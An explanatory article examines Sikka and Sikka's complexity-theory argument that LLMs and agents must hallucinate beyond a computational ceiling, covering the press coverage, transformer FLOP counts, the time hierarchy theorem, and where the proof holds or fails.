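# The Sikkas' computational-complexity argument about the limits of LLM agents

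## The paper, its claim and the ideas it rests on

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that some tasks are beyond large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their argument draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task takes. They argue that an LLM can do only a limited amount of computation on a prompt, and that the limit depends on the length of the prompt and the size of the model, not on how hard the question is. If a task needs more computation than that, the model cannot carry it out, so its answer will be wrong, or right only by accident. They hold that the same is true of agents, which are LLMs that take actions such as running code or booking a flight, and that one LLM cannot in general check another's work on tasks that exceed the limit.

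### How the paper came out

Sikka and Sikka posted the six-page paper on 10 July 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work ahead of formal publication. They posted a second version the next day and a third on 15 July. They noted on the listing that they planned to submit it to AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a large annual AI conference. Few people noticed the paper until Steven Levy wrote about it in his Wired column of 23 January 2026. The technology news sites Gizmodo, Futurism and The Register then covered it too.

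Vishal Sikka is better known as an executive than as a theorist. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1996, with a dissertation on building specialised procedures into proof systems, and later became chief technology officer of SAP, the German maker of business software. From 2014 to 2017 he ran Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies. Two years later he launched Vianai, an AI software company, which he still heads. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported at the launch that he thought AI could multiply people's efforts to solve problems as large as climate change. His son Varin, the paper's first author, lists Stanford University as his affiliation.

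Near the end of the paper, Sikka and Sikka mention work on reducing the limits they describe. As examples of efforts to augment or constrain LLMs "with rigorous approaches", they cite Vianai's website, AlphaGeometry2 (a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry) and an article on Cyc (a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge). They thank three Vianai employees, one of them for measurements, as well as the computing pioneer Alan Kay and the Stanford philosopher John Etchemendy, both early advisers to Vianai. The senior author therefore runs a company that offers a remedy for the problem he describes. He gives his affiliation under the title, and it is no reason to think the argument wrong.

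### What the headlines made of it

Sikka and Sikka claim that LLMs fail on tasks "beyond a certain complexity", a condition that much of the coverage played down. In Futurism, Landymore quoted the condition but added that the level is "pretty low", and the headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, left it out. Sikka and Sikka name tasks that they believe exceed this level, from planning delivery routes to verifying software, but do not estimate what share of functional work such tasks make up.

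The Sikkas' limit, if it is real, has applied to every LLM built on the transformer since Google researchers introduced that design in 2017. It is therefore misleading to describe the limit as a wall that AI is about to hit, as Gizmodo did in *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds*. Two months later, Arnold (2026) repeated the image in a blog post, *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*, which described a brick wall. Gizmodo also took the paper as evidence against the bet that LLMs will reach something like full autonomy if they have enough data. The paper makes no forecast about progress and does not discuss artificial general intelligence, which Gizmodo brought into the story.

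The Register seems to have stayed closer to the paper's text. The summary in Briefly's *Keep it simple, stupid* keeps the qualifier that an LLM given too complex a task will "in general" respond incorrectly. Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience* reports a reply to The Register from Amit Zavery of ServiceNow, which sells agents and makes software for automating office work. He said that ServiceNow's agents rely less on an LLM than the ones in the paper, so the paper's conclusions do not apply to them. Vishal Sikka might not object, since Landymore reports that he told Wired that components built around an LLM can overcome its limits.

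His other remarks in that interview were blunter than most of the paper. "There is no way they can be reliable," he said, and he agreed with the interviewer that people should forget about AI agents running nuclear power plants. In the paper, Sikka and Sikka advise only "extreme care" before applying LLMs to problems that require accuracy or have non-trivial complexity. The senior author does not oppose using the technology. Less than a month after the Wired column, Padmanabhan (2026), in *'AI super-users seeing productivity gains'*, reported Sikka's account of one person using AI coding tools to recreate in two weeks an online service that had taken 15 engineers nine months to build.

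### What an LLM does with a prompt

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the paper's example, "walked" splits into "walk" and "ed". N is the number of tokens in the prompt.

Today's LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width and runs to thousands in current models. In each layer, the network adjusts a token's list by comparing that token with others, an operation called self-attention. For example, it can continue "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are" instead of "is" because it compares "cabinet" with "keys", four words back. If the network compares each of the N tokens with all the others, it makes about N² comparisons, each taking roughly d multiplications. This gives the paper's limit of about N² · d operations.

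Each run of the network over its input, called a pass, produces the next token. The amount of arithmetic in a pass depends on the number of input tokens, not on their meaning. Sikka and Sikka illustrate this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They gave it prompts of 17 tokens, including a request to explain renewable energy and a request for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve. They report that the model performs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) on any prompt of that length, even though a person would find one of these questions much harder than the other.

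A whole answer takes many passes. Given "The capital of France is", the model produces "Paris" in one pass. The program then adds "Paris" to the end of the text and runs the network again, which may produce a full stop. This repeats until the answer is complete. A reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes, and the N² · d figure is the amount of computation in one pass. Some models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, generate a long stretch of text that works through the problem before they reply. The tokens in this text are called intermediate tokens, and the models that produce them are called reasoning models.

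An agent is an LLM in a loop. To repair a faulty program, for example, the LLM writes a command that runs the program's tests, the computer executes the command, and the error message goes back into the LLM's input. The LLM then writes a change to the code and another command to run the tests, and repeats this until they pass. Sikka and Sikka have many uses in mind, including payments, hotel bookings, tax returns and the control of industrial equipment. Their working definition of an agent is a system that carries out tasks using an LLM.

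### The cost of a method and the cost of a problem

Complexity theorists measure work in elementary steps and ask how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually written as n. Suppose the task is to find the tallest of n people, and each step compares the heights of two of them. A thorough but slow method compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. This formula is the method's running time as a function of input size. When some inputs take more steps than others of the same size, theorists normally quote the highest number.

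Big-O notation describes how a running time grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. A running time is O(n²) if, from some size onward, it stays below some fixed multiple of n². The pairwise method is O(n²), and so is a method that takes five times as long. In both cases, doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the work. If the work grew as n³, doubling n would multiply it by eight. Exponential growth is much faster. For n = 20, n² is 400 and n³ is 8,000, while 2ⁿ is already over a million and doubles with every further item. Strictly, big-O gives only an upper limit, so anything that is O(n²) is also O(n³).

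Comparing every pair is a needlessly slow way to find the tallest person. A faster method is to go down the line once, remembering the tallest person so far and comparing each new person with them. This does the same task in n − 1 steps, or 999 for a thousand people. The figure of 499,500 counts the steps in one method, so it doesn't show how hard the task itself is.

No method that works by comparing people two at a time can find the tallest in fewer than n − 1 comparisons. Everyone except the tallest has to come out shorter in at least one comparison, since otherwise nothing rules that person out, and each comparison rules out only one person. This makes n − 1 a lower bound for every possible method of this kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it is the number of comparisons the problem itself requires.

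Lower bounds are easy to prove in a few situations. If the answer is long, any method needs at least the time to write it down. Listing all 17,576 three-letter strings from a 26-letter alphabet, for example, takes at least 17,576 steps, counting one step per string. If every part of the input matters, any method has to read all of it. Beyond such cases proofs are hard to find, and for many problems theorists know only how many steps the best known method takes, which gives an upper bound on the steps needed but not a lower one. This distinction matters for the Sikkas' argument, which concerns tasks "requiring a certain minimum number of steps".

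### The argument, step by step

Sikka and Sikka distinguish the size of a task, n, from the length of the prompt, N. In a question about the best route through 20 cities, n is 20, while N counts every token in the question, including those that spell out the distances. They assume throughout that N is larger than n.

1. To produce a token, an LLM performs about N² · d floating-point operations. The number is the same whatever the prompt asks.

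2. A prompt can set a task that needs more steps than this. The examples in the paper include listing every string of a given length that a set of tokens allows, multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and confirming that a route through many cities is the shortest. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, provides infinitely many more, since by that theorem sufficiently more running time lets a machine solve problems it could not solve before. One can also simply write a prompt that orders the model to carry out more operations than it performs in responding.

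3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.

4. On such a task, then, the LLM does not do what the prompt asks. It still produces text, choosing one likely token after another. The result is wrong, or it is correct by accident, and Sikka and Sikka count both outcomes as hallucination, a word that ordinarily means a fluent but false statement by a model.

5. An agent uses an LLM to carry out its tasks, and any task for an LLM can also be a task for an agent. Agents therefore fail where LLMs fail.

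6. Verifying a solution is often harder than producing it. If one agent solves a problem above the ceiling and a second agent has to check the solution, the second works under the same ceiling as the first, and in general it cannot tell whether the solution is correct.

7. Reasoning models do not escape. Each intermediate token comes from the same basic operation, and a single step of the reasoning may itself call for more computation than that operation supplies. Besides, the number of tokens such a model may spend is far smaller than many tasks would need. Sikka and Sikka put this step forward as an intuition and leave a more rigorous analysis to later work.

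## How much computation a transformer does

A transformer does two main kinds of arithmetic in one pass. It compares tokens with each other, and this work grows with the square of the prompt's length. It also multiplies each token's list of numbers by large tables of fixed numbers, and this work grows in proportion to the length. Sikka and Sikka base their ceiling on the comparisons alone, but multiplying by the tables accounted for nearly all the arithmetic on the 17-token prompts they measured.

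### One pass, step by step

The model's parameters, or weights, are the fixed numbers set in training. Most of them are in tables called weight matrices. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model in the Sikkas' measurement, has 3.21 billion parameters, according to Meta's model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B model. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the model's width d as 3,072 and its number of layers as 28.

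A pass begins with a lookup. The model fetches a list of 3,072 numbers for each token, which takes almost no arithmetic. Each layer then does four things:

1. It multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The model uses queries and keys to match tokens with each other, and the value holds the content that one token contributes to another.

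2. It compares the tokens. For each pair, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. This takes about d multiplications and d additions, so all N² pairs take about 2N²d operations. The model then turns the scores into proportions and mixes the values in those proportions, which takes another 2N²d.

3. It multiplies each mixed list by a fourth weight matrix.

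4. It puts each token's list through three bigger matrices, together called the feed-forward block. Here the tokens do not interact. In Llama-3.2-3B these matrices measure 3,072 by 8,192 and hold three quarters of the layer's weights.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts a token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick the next token. A table of model sizes in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the vocabulary size as 128,256 tokens.

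In most LLMs, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This rules out about half of the token pairs, so the comparisons take about 2N²d operations per layer instead of 4N²d. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives the same count. Some researchers include the unused half because software may compute it and then discard it. Published formulas therefore differ, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several of them.

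Multiplying a list by a matrix takes two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. One layer of Llama-3.2-3B has about 100.7 million weights, or 10.7d². For N tokens, the matrices therefore take about 21Nd² operations per layer, while the comparisons take 2N²d.

Adding up all the layers gives a widely used engineering rule of thumb that a pass takes two operations per parameter per token, plus an allowance for the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential OpenAI paper on how models improve with size, uses a formula of this form.

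### The term the paper drops

Sikka and Sikka include the matrices when they give the full complexity of self-attention as O(N² · d + N · d²), but they then drop N · d², saying that N is generally much larger than d. They acknowledge exceptions, but point out that context windows are growing and that those of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hold a million tokens or more. However, a context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and most prompts are far shorter.

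Complexity theory normally allows dropping the N · d² term, because if the model stays the same and the prompt grows without limit, N² · d eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of N · d². But this happens only when the prompt is long. In the Sikkas' formula, the two terms are equal when the prompt has as many tokens as the model's width, which is 3,072 for Llama-3.2-3B. That formula leaves out the constants, and with them included, the weight matrices still take about 12 times as many operations as the comparisons at that length.

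The two parts become equal at about 37,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, and at that rate the text would be about 147,000 characters long. Larger models are also wider, so they reach this point at longer lengths. Calculated from the widths and layer counts in the same paper, it is roughly 61,000 tokens for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 107,000 for the 70 billion model and 196,000 for the 405 billion model.

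Engineers who plan the training of large models have reached similar figures. In *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, researchers then at Google DeepMind calculate that the comparisons take up most of the computation only when the text is longer than eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. They count the half of the comparisons that goes unused, and leaving it out would raise the threshold. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the comparisons make up a relatively small share of the total as long as the text is shorter than 12 times the width.

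Some prompts pass the crossover. An agent that reads a large body of code and the output of every command it has run can build up hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the Sikkas' term is then the larger one. Their own examples are much shorter. A question about the best route through 20 cities has to state 190 distances, and even at ten tokens per distance that is 1,900 tokens, plus a few sentences of instructions.

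### The 17-token measurement

The Sikkas' one measurement is 109,243,372,873 operations for 17 tokens and a width of 3,072. For those values, N² · d is 887,808. The comparisons take place in each of the 28 layers, so it is fairer to multiply by 28, which gives about 25 million. The reported count is around 4,400 times that.

That gap alone would not refute the Sikkas, since big-O notation permits any constant factor, but almost all of the operations they report come from the dropped term. The model's matrices and smaller components have 3,212,749,824 parameters in total. At two operations per parameter for each of 17 tokens, that makes 109,233,494,016 operations, or 99.99% of the Sikkas' figure.

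Only about 10 million operations remain unexplained, too few to cover the comparisons, which should take about 50 million, or 99 million if the software also computes the unused half. The tool the Sikkas used to count operations probably skipped this step. If so, their measurement includes none of the work on which they base their ceiling.

Measuring a second, longer prompt would have exposed the problem. If the number of operations were proportional to N² · d, doubling the prompt from 17 tokens to 34 would quadruple it. Under the fuller formula, it only doubles, to about 219 billion. Sikka and Sikka tried different questions but report a result for only one length, which isn't enough to show how the number of operations grows with prompt length.

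For prompts of ordinary length, the actual limit on computation in one pass is much higher than the paper's. With 1,000 tokens, N² · d over 28 layers is 86 billion operations, but multiplying by the weight matrices alone takes 6.4 trillion, about 75 times as many. A task must therefore require correspondingly more operations to exceed what the model performs.

The Sikkas' more basic observation, that the work in a pass depends on the prompt's length and not on its meaning, is correct for a standard transformer. The matrices have the same dimensions whether the prompt is about renewable energy or contains an algebra puzzle, and each multiplication counts as one operation, whatever the numbers. An argument that needs only some fixed limit per pass can replace N² · d with 2PN + 2LdN², where P is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers.

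### From one pass to a whole response

The paper is unclear about whether its ceiling covers a single pass or a whole reply. In one version, Sikka and Sikka give N² · d as the number of operations needed to generate a single token, while in another they give it as the number the LLM performs on an input of length N. Later in both versions, they propose giving the LLM a task that requires more operations than it performs "in response, given the length of the prompt" and the model's properties. They therefore treat the computation in a response as determined by the prompt's length and the model, but it also depends on the length of the reply.

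After the first pass, the program stores the keys and values it has computed in a key-value cache, so it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. It puts only the newest token through the layers, comparing that token's query with all the stored keys. With N tokens in the text, each new token takes about 2P + 4LdN operations, which grows linearly with N rather than quadratically. For Llama-3.2-3B and a short text, this is about 6.4 billion operations, a seventeenth of what the model used on the 17-token prompt.

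So N² · d overstates the computation needed to add one token to a long text. The Sikkas' figure is still partly justified, because the new token depends on the stored results, and computing those took a number of comparisons that grows with N².

Let M be the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply together. Each token goes through the weight matrices once, at a cost of 2P operations, which makes 2PM in total. The comparisons need a short sum. The first token has only itself to draw on, the second has two tokens, and so on up to M, which adds up to about M²/2 pairs. At 4d operations per pair in each of L layers, they take 2LdM². The whole response therefore costs roughly

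2PM + 2LdM²

operations. The formula for generating a sequence in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a study of how models search for solutions, has the same structure, with one term that grows with the number of tokens and another that grows with its square.

The table applies this to Llama-3.2-3B with a 17-token prompt. The last row fills the model's context window of 131,072 tokens.

| Tokens in all | Weight matrices (trillion operations) | Comparisons (trillion operations) | Total (trillion operations) | Multiple of the first pass |
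|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (first pass only) | 0.109 | 0.00005 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 1,017 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 61 |
| 10,017 | 64.4 | 17.3 | 81.6 | 747 |
| 131,072 | 842 | 2,955 | 3,798 | about 35,000 |

With a reply of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, the same 17-token question takes about 750 times as much computation as the single pass the Sikkas measured. Without the cache, it would take about 3.5 million times as much, but most of that would be repeated arithmetic, so the figure with the cache better measures how much the model computes.

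The amount of computation in a response, unlike that in a single pass, also varies with the question. The model ends a reply by producing a special "stop" token, and the text so far determines when it does this. A request for a one-word answer and a request for an essay can have the same number of tokens, but the model will do far more arithmetic for the essay. The Sikkas' claim that an LLM performs the same number of operations "regardless of the specific input" is therefore correct for the first pass but wrong for the whole response.

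A model that has to fit its prompt and reply into one context window can still do only a limited amount of computation. For Llama-3.2-3B, the maximum is about 3.8 quadrillion operations. Sikka and Sikka could restate their argument with this number, which would raise their limit by a factor of 35,000 for a 17-token prompt. A task can exceed even the higher limit after a modest increase in size if the number of operations it requires grows exponentially. The formula doesn't measure whether a model can use the extra operations well. It also leaves out computation outside the model, such as running a program for an agent.

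### Designs that change the formula

Not every LLM follows this formula. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the rule of two operations per parameter ignores the comparisons and assumes that all models have the same kind of architecture.

A common variant is the mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral-8×7B uses two of its eight experts per token in each layer, so each token uses only a quarter of the feed-forward weights. For these models, P must count only the parameters that a token uses, which can be far fewer than the model contains. The router selects different experts for different tokens but always the same number of them, so a difficult prompt still requires no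 more arithmetic than an easy one of the same length.

Several other techniques make attention more efficient, though not all of them reduce the number of operations. FlashAttention, which many models use, handles the comparisons in small blocks so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. This saves time and memory, but How To Scale Your Model points out that the operation count still grows with the square of the length. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, lets several sets of queries share the same keys and values. This shrinks the cache and two of the weight matrices but doesn't change the number of comparisons.

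Sparse attention does change the count, because each token uses a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. If the selection never exceeds k tokens, the main comparisons take work proportional to N · k · d. Choosing the selection takes additional work. Mamba, a design that some developers combine with attention or use in its place, doesn't make these comparisons. A Mamba layer condenses the text so far into a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with each token. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* gives a formula in which the work per token depends on the dimensions of the layer and not on the length of the text. The computation for a model made entirely of such layers therefore has no N² · d term.

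These savings do not help a model get past a computation ceiling. With the same width and number of layers, a model with sparse attention or Mamba layers performs fewer operations on a long prompt than one with full attention, so its ceiling is lower. The savings let developers use longer texts or bigger models.

Looped transformers, by contrast, run the same layers several times before producing a token, so they perform more operations with the same number of parameters. With r rounds through all the layers, a pass takes about r times as many operations as the usual formula gives. If r is fixed in advance, the Sikkas' observation still applies, since every prompt of a given length gets the same amount of computation. But one version of the Universal Transformer, a looped design from 2018, learns when to stop processing each token, up to a set maximum number of rounds. Such a model can use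 more computation on a harder prompt than on an easier one of the same length, even within a single pass.

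## The theorem and where its proof holds or fails

Sikka and Sikka condense their argument into Theorem 1. They conclude that if a prompt of N tokens contains a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N, then an LLM, or an agent that uses one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

Sikka and Sikka's proof is two sentences long. In the first, they cite the time hierarchy theorem. If one running time grows faster than another, as n² does compared with n, a computer can solve some yes/no problems within the longer time but not within the shorter. In the second, they conclude that LLMs will not correctly carry out any task that requires more time than O(N² · d), which they take to include their own examples and infinitely many other tasks. When the press took up the paper in January 2026, they had not revised it on arXiv since July 2025, so the proof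 was still the same.

The second sentence does not follow from the first. A weaker statement is true, and theorists have proved a precise version of it for transformers.

### The time hierarchy theorem

In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) measured running time by counting the steps a Turing machine takes. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules and several unlimited tapes divided into squares. In one step it reads a symbol on each tape, overwrites it and moves each tape by at most one square. Hartmanis and Stearns chose it because it works much like a real computer.

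They wanted to know whether more time always lets such machines solve more problems. The theorem shows that no single running time, such as n⁵, is enough for every problem a computer can solve. Its usual modern form compares two running times, T(n) and U(n). If T(n) · log T(n) divided by U(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, then some machine solves a yes/no problem within U(n) steps that no machine solves within T(n) steps. A machine must be able to calculate both functions fast enough to keep track of its own time, which is true of n², 2ⁿ and other common running times.

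The logarithm adds little. If T(n) is n² and n is 1,000, then T(n) is a million and its logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so their product is about 20 million, compared with a billion for n³.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. Every Turing machine has a finite description, so one can list them all. Suppose the list contains only machines that answer within T(n) steps, and the inputs are numbered too. The table shows some made-up answers.

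| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Machine 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Machine 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| New machine | no | yes | no |

The new machine reverses the answers on the diagonal, shown in bold. Its answer differs from machine 1's on input 1, from machine 2's on input 2, and so on. Therefore, no machine on the list solves the same problem as the new machine.

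The new machine's input is the description of a machine, followed by filler. It simulates that machine on this same input to find its answer, counting the steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Simulating a machine takes longer than running it directly, so the new machine needs more time than the machines on the list. The filler makes the input long enough for the extra time to be sufficient for the simulation.

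The required gap between T(n) and U(n) depends on how efficiently one machine can imitate another. The new machine has a fixed number of tapes, but some machines on the list have more. Hartmanis and Stearns recorded all the imitated tapes on a single tape, which can square the running time, so they required U(n) to outgrow T(n)². In 1966, Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, reduced the running time to T(n) · log T(n). Their method uses a second tape for copying and usually moves only a short stretch of symbols near the reading head at each step.

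Sikka and Sikka cite only the 1965 paper, whose condition requires the square of the smaller time bound to grow more slowly than the larger bound. This does not cover their example of n and n², or n² and n³, the pair closest to their own theorem. The 1966 version covers both pairs, so the citation error does not affect their argument.

### Some problem, but which one?

The hard problem in this proof is artificial. Theorists construct it so that every fast machine gets the answer wrong for at least one input. The theorem guarantees that such problems exist, but it does not show that planning a route or multiplying matrices is one of them. There is also no general way to find out. Hartmanis and Stearns worked mostly with machines that print endless sequences of zeros and ones, and they proved that no procedure can decide, for every such sequence, whether a machine can print it within a given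 running time, so each task needs its own proof. Sikka and Sikka write that LLMs will fail on tasks "such as the ones in our examples above", but they assume this about their examples without proving it.

The theorem also guarantees less failure than the Sikkas need. If a problem is not solvable within T(n) steps, then every machine that runs within that limit gets some inputs wrong, but not necessarily all or even most of them. For example, a machine that always answers "no" to a yes/no problem is right whenever the correct answer is no. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that changing finitely many answers never makes a sequence harder or easier in their classification, because a machine can store a list of corrections. The same holds for yes/no problems, so a machine limited to T(n) steps must fail on infinitely many inputs, but these could still be rare.

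It therefore does not follow that an LLM will "unavoidably" give a wrong answer to a particular prompt. Sikka and Sikka avoid this difficulty by also counting accidentally correct answers as hallucinations. This changes the conclusion to one about how the model arrived at its answer, which may still be right. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, urge caution about the practical meaning of diagonal arguments in general, including earlier proofs that hallucination is inevitable.

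### One pass and a whole response

The N² · d limit applies to one pass, but Theorem 1 is about a response, which can take thousands of passes. The software writer Hillel Wayne raised this objection on Lobsters, a forum for programmers. He argued that Sikka and Sikka confuse next-token prediction with the LLM's total output. He compared their reasoning to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle.

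A processor can do something like compare two numbers in one clock cycle. Sorting a thousand numbers takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, so the processor spreads them over many cycles and keeps partial results in memory. An LLM can do something similar if it writes partial results as tokens and reads them in later passes.

Sikka and Sikka give a partial answer in their remarks on reasoning models, where they argue that a single step may need more computation than one pass supplies. But sorting a list also takes more computation than one clock cycle supplies, so programmers divide the work into smaller steps. Any task that a Turing machine can do can be divided into steps that each change only a few symbols. Their other answer, that a model can write only so many tokens, is stronger, but it replaces the theorem's limit with a limit on the length of the response.

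The Sikkas also weaken the theorem when they write that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". One LLM could write the first half of a calculation, and a second copy could read it and write the rest. A single LLM does much the same whenever it continues from its own text, so if two copies can exceed the theorem's limit this way, one can too.

Sikka and Sikka themselves overreached beyond the forward pass when they put the words "response" and "LLM-based agent" into the theorem. *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay from Web Directions, a company that runs conferences for web developers, is too lenient on them. It says the theorem is true but covers only the forward pass, and it blames those who applied the theorem to systems with tools.

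Sikka and Sikka do not mention agents in the proof, but earlier in the paper they say that all of an agent's operations are limited to O(N² · d) because an agent carries out its tasks using an LLM. When an agent runs a program, however, a processor outside the LLM does the arithmetic, so the limit does not apply to that arithmetic.

### Upper limits where the proof needs lower bounds

Big-O notation gives only an upper limit, so a task "of complexity O(n³)" may be as easy as finding the tallest of n people. Read literally, Theorem 1 therefore implies that LLMs must hallucinate on that task.

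Sikka and Sikka clearly mean a lower bound, since elsewhere they write about tasks whose "minimum computational complexity" is cubic or higher. Theorists write this as Ω(n³), meaning that for large enough n, every possible method takes at least some fixed multiple of n³ steps. To prove that a model fails, one needs an upper bound on the model's work, which big-O expresses correctly, and a larger lower bound on the work the task requires, which should be written with Ω instead.

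Replacing O(n³) with Ω(n³) in the theorem fixes the wording but makes the condition much harder to meet. For many practical tasks, nobody has proved such a bound. The time hierarchy theorem does not provide one for these tasks, since its lower bounds apply to artificial problems.

### A single prompt

Even a proven lower bound of Ω(n³) would describe only growth rates, which don't determine what happens on a particular prompt. Suppose a task with n = 100 requires exactly n³ operations, or one million, and its prompt has N = 120 tokens. For a model of width 3,072, such as Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's ceiling is 120² × 3,072, or about 44 million operations. The task meets the conditions of Theorem 1 but requires far fewer operations than the ceiling allows.

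If N remains 1.2 times n, the task does not exceed the paper's ceiling until n reaches about 4,400. The fuller formula from the previous section, which includes the weight matrices, gives a much higher count for one pass, about 770 billion operations for the 120-token prompt. With that formula, a task of n³ operations with n just below N exceeds a single pass only once the prompt reaches about 204,000 tokens, more than Llama-3.2-3B's context window can hold. In these cases the operation count alone cannot show that the model must fail, though the model may still be unable to use those operations to do the task.

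The condition that n is smaller than N does not help the proof, because a longer prompt raises the paper's ceiling on how much the model can compute. Often n is much smaller than N. For example, a prompt that asks for the product of two n-by-n matrices has to contain 2n² numbers. At one token or more per number, N² is at least 4n⁴, so the ceiling is always higher than the n³ steps of the textbook method.

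Constant factors don't affect the hierarchy theorem, although they matter a great deal on a single prompt. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that for any Turing machine there is another that does the same work in half as many steps by packing several symbols into one. Multiplying a running time by a constant therefore doesn't change its class. A given model has a fixed width d, so N² · d is in the same class as N², whether d is 3 or 3,072.

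### A model of fixed size

A Turing machine in the hierarchy theorem has to handle inputs of every length. A deployed LLM reads at most one context window of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite. On a finite set of inputs, growth rates have no meaning, and in principle a machine could look up every answer in a table.

Nobody could build such a table, because Llama-3.2-3B's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10⁸⁶ different 17-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model therefore has to work out or guess most answers.

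A counting argument suits a model of fixed size better than the time hierarchy theorem does. If each of Llama-3.2-3B's 3.21 billion parameters takes up 16 bits, its weights have at most about 2 to the power of 51 billion possible settings. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, each setting gives one assignment of yes or no to all the 17-token prompts. But there are 2 to the power of 7 × 10⁸⁶ possible assignments, so almost all of them match no setting of the weights, even if the model writes intermediate tokens. This proves that a model of this size has limits, but again it doesn't identify a task that the model can't do, and most of the assignments follow no rule that anyone would want a model to learn.

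Part of Wayne's objection is that, with enough predictions, an LLM can eventually solve any decidable problem, meaning any problem that some program always answers correctly. This is true only if the LLM has unlimited room for its partial results, but context windows are finite.

### A version that holds

Applying a result about Turing machines to transformers requires showing how well each can simulate the other. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved results in both directions. A transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more, taking about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their transformers are idealised in some ways. For example, they store numbers with more digits as the text gets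 longer, while a real model uses a fixed number of bits.

A Turing machine needs only about n² steps to imitate a transformer that answers in a single pass. By the time hierarchy theorem, there is a yes/no problem that a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps but not in n², even allowing for the extra logarithmic factors. No transformer can solve that problem in one pass, because a Turing machine could then solve it in about n² steps by imitating the transformer. This is close to what Sikka and Sikka wanted to prove, though n now stands for the length of the whole input, and the result only guarantees that a transformer gets some inputs wrong.

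Merrill and Sabharwal's other result shows that a transformer can get past this limit and solve the same problem by writing about n³ intermediate tokens. Together, the two results imply that a transformer needs between about n^1.5 and n³ intermediate tokens for the hardest problems that a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps. For a 1,000-token input, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is between roughly 32,000 and a billion tokens. Today's models can write 32,000 tokens, but a billion is far beyond the million-token context windows that Sikka and Sikka mention.

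In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved a hierarchy theorem for transformers themselves in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. The paper treats the number of intermediate tokens as a resource, like the running time of a Turing machine. If r(n) is at least n, raising the token limit from about r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before, for any positive ε, however small. For example, about n^1.01 tokens are enough for some problems that no transformer can solve with any fixed multiple of n.

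A Turing machine can read the description of another machine and imitate it, but Le and colleagues could see no clear way for one transformer to do this with another. So instead of using a diagonal argument on transformers, they started from the known imitation results, which on their own show only that t⁹ tokens can do more than t tokens.

To narrow the gap, they padded the input with filler symbols. The problem still takes the same number of tokens to solve, but that number is smaller relative to the input's length. They used this to show that if r(n)^(1+ε) tokens were no better than r(n), then r(n)^(1+2ε) would be no better than r(n)^(1+ε). Repeating the step enough times would make even r(n)^9 no better than r(n), which contradicts the first result.

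This theorem also guarantees that hard problems exist but doesn't identify a practical one. Other researchers have studied particular tasks, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites lower bounds on how many intermediate tokens transformers need for several natural algorithmic problems.

For an actual model, the Sikkas' argument is strongest if it uses the total number of operations instead of a growth rate. This total includes all the operations that go into a response, across every pass and, for an agent, every program it runs. If any method that is always right on inputs of a certain size needs more operations than this for at least one such input, the system cannot be right on all inputs of that size. It may still be right on many of them, so the argument shows that the system is unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that it must "unavoidably hallucinate".

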